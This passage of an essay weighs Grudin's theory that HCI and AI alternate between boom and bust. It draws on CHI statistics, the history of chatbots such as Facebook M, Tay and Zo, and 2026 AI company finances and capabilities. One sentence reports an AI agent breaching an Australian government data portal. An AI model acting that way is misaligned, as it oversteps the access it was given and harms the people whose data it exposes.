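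CHI researchers apparently did not soon regain this money. In a later review, a panel picked ten random awards that the NSF programme had made between 1999 and 2002 and looked for the recipients in a large index of HCI publications. None was among the 506 authors with at least ten publications. So the fields did compete for NSF grants, but HCI lost ground in an AI winter, when it should have gained according to Grudin's rule.

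The 1980s are awkward for the opposite reason, because HCI grew during an AI summer. SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group for HCI, formed in 1982, and more than 1,000 people attended the first official CHI conference in 1983, the year DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme. Grudin can fairly credit the founding to the laboratories of the preceding winter, but it is harder to credit them with what followed. After Apple's Macintosh succeeded in 1985, computer scientists joined the psychologists at CHI, including leading graphics researchers who moved from their own conference and some AI researchers who wanted to help people use tools. Grudin's timeline marks three high points for HCI: Sketchpad, the 1970s laboratories and acceptance by computer science departments. It leaves out the conference and the Macintosh, which both belong to the 1980s AI summer.

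Counts of published papers do not show alternation either. In *The Sharply Decreasing Disruptiveness of HCI*, Chen and Li (2025) found 75 CHI papers in 1982 (counting a forerunner of the official conference), 72 in 2000, 302 in 2010 and 879 in 2023. Organisers decide how many papers to accept, so the similar totals for 1982 and 2000 do not prove that HCI stagnated in the 1990s. But the rapid growth came after 2000, and much of it coincided with a new AI boom.

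### Cheap computers as a rival explanation

*Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) explains the rise of HCI without mentioning AI summers or winters. Early PC developers ignored the needs of ordinary users. As PCs spread, the resulting problems became obvious, and psychologists, human-factors specialists and computer scientists created HCI to deal with them.

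The PC boom cannot fully explain HCI's growth, because the laboratories of the 1970s came before it. But it explains HCI's later growth better than competition with AI does. Cheap computers kept spreading through the AI summer of the 1980s and the winter of the 1990s, and HCI grew in both decades. Grudin emphasizes falling prices, and writes that CHI took up GUIs only after they succeeded commercially, although they had existed since the early 1960s.

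Cheap computers may also explain why HCI grew in the 1990s as AI declined. They helped destroy the market for LISP machines, the expensive workstations of the AI boom, while creating the mass of discretionary users that CHI studied. The two fields could therefore have moved in opposite directions even without competing. Competition is still needed to explain particular losses, such as the rejected proposals at MCC and the diverted NSF grants.

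### The convergence Grudin expected

By 2009, Grudin thought falling prices were about to bring AI and HCI together, and he called greater interaction between them "all but inevitable". Machine learning could by then run on standard PCs or on servers that people reached through a browser. Since CHI takes up technologies as they come into wide use, he expected AI to move into its mainstream. He also expected AI researchers to need usable products. He worried mainly about where the two groups would meet, because attendance at both fields' conferences had peaked years earlier, membership of their ACM groups had fallen, and many prominent HCI researchers had left computer science departments for information schools.

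In 2016, Farooq and Grudin went further, arguing that human–computer interaction was giving way to "integration", a partnership in which people and software both act with some autonomy. For decades computers had responded to a command and then waited for the next, but now they also worked when nobody was using them. In their example, an alarm clock checks the weather overnight and wakes its owner 16 minutes early so that she will reach a meeting on time. They concluded that the preparation Licklider had expected to take five years had taken 50, and that the partnership he predicted had arrived.

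That conclusion depends on a loose definition of partnership. Their main real-world example is TurboTax, which asks people about their taxes and fills in the forms, and they acknowledge that they don't know firsthand how it was designed. A well-planned questionnaire could do much of what they describe. They also see risks in software that takes the initiative. People may assume that a program that behaves considerately in one situation will do so in others, and a website may be designed to keep visitors who would rather leave.

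The essay is also hard to reconcile with Grudin's earlier position. In 2009 he replied to Negroponte that a computer is safe if the person in charge understands the situation. Seven years later he encouraged designers to build software that reads the context and acts on it.

Lopes (2025), in *What if the "I" in HCI stands for Integration?*, uses "integration" in a different sense, for devices joined to the body, such as electrodes that move a learner's muscles. Farooq and Grudin had set such devices aside for later.

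The forecast of convergence has held up better than the claim of alternation. Chen and Li list machine learning among the most frequent keywords of innovative HCI papers from 2016 onwards. Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) found that 153 of the roughly 4,077 papers published at CHI between 2020 and 2024 engaged with large language models. That is under 4%, but the period began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the share was probably higher by 2024.

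### Whether HCI is in winter now

Convergence should weaken the old rivalry, because an AI boom gives HCI researchers more to study. But in *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026) apply Grudin's cycle to the present and write that HCI "has been enduring a winter" while AI flourishes. They cite the falling impact of HCI papers, "rampant LLM-ification", frustrated users and failed products such as the AI Pin. They think better teaching can bring a new summer, and have written a textbook for that purpose.

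For falling impact they cite Chen and Li, who measured something else. Chen and Li's index of disruptiveness shows whether later researchers cite a paper on its own or together with the older work it built on:

D = (f − b) / (f + b + o)

Here f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and o is the number that cite only the references. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only the references, D is 4/20, or 0.2. Any score above zero counts as disruptive. The index barely correlates with how often a paper is cited (r = 0.02), and Chen and Li distinguish it from academic impact.

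They found a large decline. Among CHI papers with enough citation data, 81% were disruptive in 1982, 72% in 2000, 44% in 2010 and 19% in 2020. But the share fell between 1982 and 2000, a period that included both an AI summer and an AI winter, so the decline does not follow AI's cycle. The number of disruptive papers rose from 48 in 1982 to 142 in 2020, while the total number of papers grew much faster. The decline is not unique to HCI, although it was steeper there than in science as a whole. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) covers more than 100 studies of the question, and the large majority report a decline.

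The citation of Pang and colleagues for "LLM-ification" is more accurate. They do raise concerns about the validity of some of this research. But Grudin's convergence would also produce a growing number of CHI papers about language models, so that growth is poor evidence that AI is crowding HCI out.

According to Bozzon, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *Papers Chairs' Welcome*, submissions to CHI rose from 4,046 in 2024 to 5,014 in 2025 and 6,730 in 2026. That is a rise of 66% in two years, though the chairs give it as 60%. Language models may have inflated the count by making papers easier to write. If most of the extra papers were poor, however, a much larger share would probably fail the first round of review. CHI 2026's *Insights into the papers track first round outcomes* (2025) shows that the share going through fell only slightly, from 40.4% in 2024 to 39.3% in 2025 and 38.7% in 2026.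 These figures could hide some decline in quality if reviewers grade papers against each other.

Attendance has risen much less. IML Dresden's *ACM CHI 2025 in Yokohama* (2025) gives 5,675 participants, about 500 of them online, which leaves roughly 5,175 on site. IML Dresden (2026) reports 5,254 on site in Barcelona the next year. Attendance probably grew so little because space was short. The CHI Steering Committee (2026) wrote that the conference had sold out two years running and that few venues could hold it at an affordable price.

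These figures are hard to reconcile with a winter in academic HCI. Like the membership of AI's special interest group in the 1970s, they measure people and attention, so they cannot show whether HCI has lost funding or influence over products. Hornbæk and colleagues may be right to worry about influence. They expect attention to move from models to applications once AI development stagnates, but submissions to CHI have reached a record without that stagnation.

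## Whether the cycle fits chatbots and large language models

Grudin based his cycle on government sponsors, but he later looked for the same pattern in commercial products. In their 2019 paper, Grudin and Jacques divided conversational software into three kinds by how many topics it covers and how deeply. Other researchers have adopted the scheme, for example in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024). In his 2023 article, Grudin gave typical conversation lengths and placed ChatGPT in the scheme.

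| Kind of agent | Coverage | Typical conversation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent assistant | Many topics, shallow | 1–3 exchanges | Siri, Alexa |
| Task-focused chatbot | One task, deeper | 3–7 exchanges | Domino's pizza-ordering bot |
| Virtual companion | Many topics, often at length | Ten to hundreds of exchanges | ELIZA (a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist), Zo, ChatGPT |

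ChatGPT fits the last row only loosely, because people also use it to look up quick facts and produce finished work. The poor commercial record of earlier companions may therefore not predict how well ChatGPT will do.

### The chatbot boom of 2015 to 2018

Apple's Siri caused a sensation in 2011, and rivals hurried to copy it. Within a few years, people were using these assistants mainly to play music, set alarms and check the weather, and the assistants sold few products for the companies that made them.

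Task-focused chatbots came next. In August 2015 Facebook announced M, an assistant in its Messenger app that would make purchases, arrange travel and book restaurants. The next year Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the messaging company LINE launched tools for building chatbots. At the height of the boom, platform owners reported about a million chatbots worldwide.

Gartner, a technology advisory firm, forecast in 2016 that 80% of new business applications would use chatbots by 2020. It also expected more than half of enterprises to spend more on bots than on traditional mobile apps by 2021. In 2017 it forecast that chatbots would power 85% of customer service interactions by 2022. Grudin calls these projections "hopelessly exaggerated", though he gives no figures for what happened.

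Facebook shut M down in January 2018. Grudin writes that Facebook had released it to a small number of people in 2017, with human staff completing the tasks that the software could not. But Forrester's *The State Of Chatbots* (October 2016) had already listed M as a "hybrid bot-and-human" assistant. Human help was evidently part of the design, and Facebook hoped to learn from the difficult cases and automate them, but there were too many.

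Other chatbots disappointed users.Seventy per cent of those on Messenger reportedly could not answer simple questions, although Grudin does not say who tested them or how. Mumbrella's *Chatbots were the next big thing in 2016* also described excitement that "kind of fizzled out", but it quoted two of the commentators Grudin relies on, so it is only partly independent evidence.

Grudin describes three chatbots that worked well, "even brilliantly", before their owners closed them. An airline retired a check-in assistant with a young woman's persona because so many users sexually abused it. The second gained customers too slowly to cover its staff's pay. The developers of the third spent years removing the need for human helpers, then found that the market was too small.

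The rest of AI continued to grow despite the bust, as it had when machine translation collapsed in 1966. Senator dates the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, to 2017, just before M closed. By 2024 corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion a year.

### A companion that people liked

In late 2016, Microsoft launched Zo, a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old woman. Months earlier, it had withdrawn a predecessor, Tay, which organised pranksters had provoked into racist remarks within 16 hours. Zo ran for about two and a half years and had over a million users and 100 million exchanges. Brinkman and Grudin (2024) examined the complete chat logs of 2,000 people in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*. Some wanted friendship or advice, and others wanted to make Zo say something offensive.

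Zo was expensive to run. Its list of trigger words and phrases grew to more than 100,000, and staff monitored conversations around the clock. The team added a feature that offered a helpline link to people who mentioned suicide. Pranksters then faked distress to send emergency services out on false calls, and Microsoft had to remove the feature.

People who held the longest conversations tended to stop using Zo sooner. Grudin suggests they may have minded that Zo remembered nothing about them the next day, but the logs show only a correlation. Microsoft never found a source of revenue to cover the costs.

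Grudin summarises the commercial pattern as an "explosive entrance followed by a plateau, incremental improvements, and elusive revenue". This resembles his older cycle, but funding can stop for a different reason. DARPA lost patience when promised machines did not appear, whereas Microsoft closed Zo, which people enjoyed, because the company could not make it profitable. Closure was not inevitable, since Zo's Chinese counterpart, Xiaoice, reportedly had hundreds of millions of users, and Microsoft spun it off as a separate business in 2020.

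### Who pays, and how long they can wait

Grudin's main amendment to the cycle is about who pays for AI. Governments funded it for decades. Then about half a dozen technology companies paid for intelligent assistants, and thousands of companies later paid for task-focused chatbots, hoping to save on staff. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised billions of dollars from outside investors. Amazon and Twitter had survived for years without a profit, so Grudin reasoned that patient investors would give AI companies time to solve their other problems.

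This substantially changes the theory. In his account, earlier winters depended on a few sponsors losing faith, but no single official can stop thousands of investors from funding AI. Investors can leave faster than governments, though, because a shareholder can sell the same day, while a research grant may run for years after its sponsor becomes disillusioned. Brinkman and Grudin were less confident about investors' patience in 2024, writing that the major companies had plenty of money but "Wall Street is impatient".

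Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, but also reports that investors worried about a bubble.

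### The obstacles Grudin saw in 2023

In March 2023, as OpenAI was releasing GPT-4, Grudin wrote that "prediction is not possible". He offered the history of chatbots as a framework for judging new developments. He also described several obstacles that language models would have to overcome.

Grudin saw little evidence that anyone could profit from online conversation, and he thought free products from Microsoft and Google might undercut a paid ChatGPT. Brinkman and Grudin later estimated that Microsoft would need over a century to recover its $13 billion investment from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They assumed 20 million subscriptions at $5 and annual revenue of $100 million, which is correct only if subscribers pay $5 a year. At $5 a month, annual revenue would be $1.2 billion and recovery would take about 11 years.

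Customers have since proved willing to pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That quarter's revenue exceeded Microsoft's entire $13 billion investment. OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The remaining obstacle is making a lasting profit.

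Earlier companion chatbots could avoid showing what they couldn't answer. ELIZA could turn a question back on the user, and Zo could change the subject. Grudin thought ChatGPT's confident errors were a serious problem because it has to compete with search engines, which leave users to judge the sites they list.

Models still differ greatly in how well they avoid such errors, so users cannot assume that a given model will usually avoid them. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October 2026 report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

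Grudin wrote that language models had no picture of the person they were addressing, so users might have to describe themselves in every conversation. A teacher has such a picture, and explains an idea differently to a six-year-old and a professor. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT a memory that carries details between conversations, which removes much of the repetition, but remembering that someone is a nurse is still much less than knowing what she understands. Memory also makes a privacy concern Grudin raised more serious, that someone might use a court case to obtain what a person has revealed to a chatbot.

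Grudin expected the first threats to come from malicious people using AI, not from AI itself. People have misused AI as he expected. The Record reported in October 2026 that Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have also caused harm. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government data portal (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

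Grudin treated misuse mainly as a burden, which it was for Zo. Misuse has since also created a market. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes cybersecurity products as a major focus of OpenAI's business.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's release, language models have not reached the plateau that, in Grudin's pattern, follows a spectacular entrance. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient programs can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports a specialist's judgment that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, followed in November and was also found with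 AI.

These results are hard to reconcile with Brinkman and Grudin's view that language models were at the "reptile stage", responding quickly and confidently without reflecting. They are also what early AI researchers hoped for. In 1957 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

Results in mathematics may make AI look more capable than it is in other fields, because a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can catch a model's mistakes. Most business and medical questions have no such check. But more than a billion people now use AI, and models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI was not so widely used in 1987, when DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle.

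A more capable model is not necessarily a better product. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record on a combined index of benchmarks. Several early testers still disliked it. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had much to do to make its models easier to use and work with. The weakness he described is an HCI problem, and it may have reduced OpenAI's sales.

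### Whether the money will last

Anthropic and OpenAI have grown rapidly but face large financial risks. The figures for Anthropic come from Nolan and from the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and those for OpenAI come from Forlini and from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

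| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion a year at the November rate |
| Recent growth | 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second | Roughly flat for two months |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion in September, including credit, before the share sale | $130 billion, according to an unnamed source |
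| Main demand on it | $895.4 billion in spending commitments | $45 billion in cash expected to go this year |

Anthropic's operating loss looks manageable. It includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without them the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The commitments are a bigger risk, since they equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, so Anthropic has time, but it will have to keep growing.

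OpenAI's position is weaker. Its November revenue rate was about 20% below its own expectations, and investors have been slow to fill a $20 billion funding round. If the unnamed source is right, OpenAI's reserves would cover nearly three years of spending at this year's pace. The revenue rate is an informal figure that companies calculate by extending a shorter period's sales over a year, and OpenAI would not explain its method to Forlini. The company replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its revenue rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

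None of this is yet a case of customers leaving because models cannot do what their makers promised. The greater danger is that the models will work but their makers will earn too little to cover what they spent. Something similar happened to the makers of LISP machines in the 1980s. Competition could cause such losses. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and in December Amazon released its first open model.

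Only a failure of capability would closely match Grudin's idea of an AI winter, which depends on broken promises. A financial failure could still hurt research badly. Senator notes that researchers have moved from universities to industry because large models need so much infrastructure, so their work now depends more directly on company budgets.

Warnings of a winter can be premature too. *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, October 2025) reported that corporate buyers were questioning the returns on AI and that projects were stuck in "pilot purgatory". Senator cited an MIT project's estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Over the following year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold. That growth shows that failed pilots were a poor guide to total demand, though one company's revenue cannot show that most pilots succeeded.

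### Comparison with the expert-systems bust

Senator sees clear parallels between language models and the expert systems of the 1980s. Both offered a new way to capture knowledge and required special hardware, and enthusiasm for both spread rapidly. The number of AAAI conference papers with language models in their titles rose from 1 in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

Expert systems also failed for reasons that apply less today. They were expensive to fill with knowledge, while language models learn from vast amounts of text. Expert systems also often handled too small a part of a job to matter. A program that diagnosed illness saved doctors little time, since diagnosis takes up little of their day. Today's models can write a report, search for information and produce working software, so they can take over more of a job.

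What happened in the 1980s is also evidence against some of Grudin's business advice. He points out that shopkeepers often did better than miners in the gold rushes, and suggests that AI companies might do better by selling tools to people who build chatbots. According to Senator, companies that sold expert-system "shells", tools that contained no knowledge, failed because customers wanted complete systems. Language models already contain broad knowledge, so companies that sell access to them may avoid that problem.

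The current boom is also far larger. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, half of Grudin's figure for AI that year and a tiny fraction of the 2024 total. Richer companies can survive longer, but their troubles also spread further. After the report on OpenAI's revenue, shares in the AI chipmaker Nvidia fell 8% in a day, although a Senate hearing with its chief executive had also unsettled investors.

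Senator described three possible endings for a boom. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of expectations and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly and the technology becomes one tool among many. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator thought realism far more likely than either a superhuman AI or a disaster caused by careless deployment.

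AI's progress since then has made an explosion more plausible, at least in mathematics and software. Investors could still lose money even if one happened, just as the dot-com crash ruined many companies that had rightly promised the internet would transform the world.

### How the 1999 forecasts look now

Kurzweil and Moravec's forecasts of ultraintelligence between 2029 and 2039 now look much less extravagant. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, though he had earlier thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published the same month, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

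Two people's estimates cannot settle the matter, and matching human experts would still fall short of ultraintelligence. But the failed forecasts of the 1960s are now weak evidence against the 1999 forecasts. Simon and Good were extrapolating from programs that could do very little of what people do. Forecasters today can extrapolate from systems that already write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.
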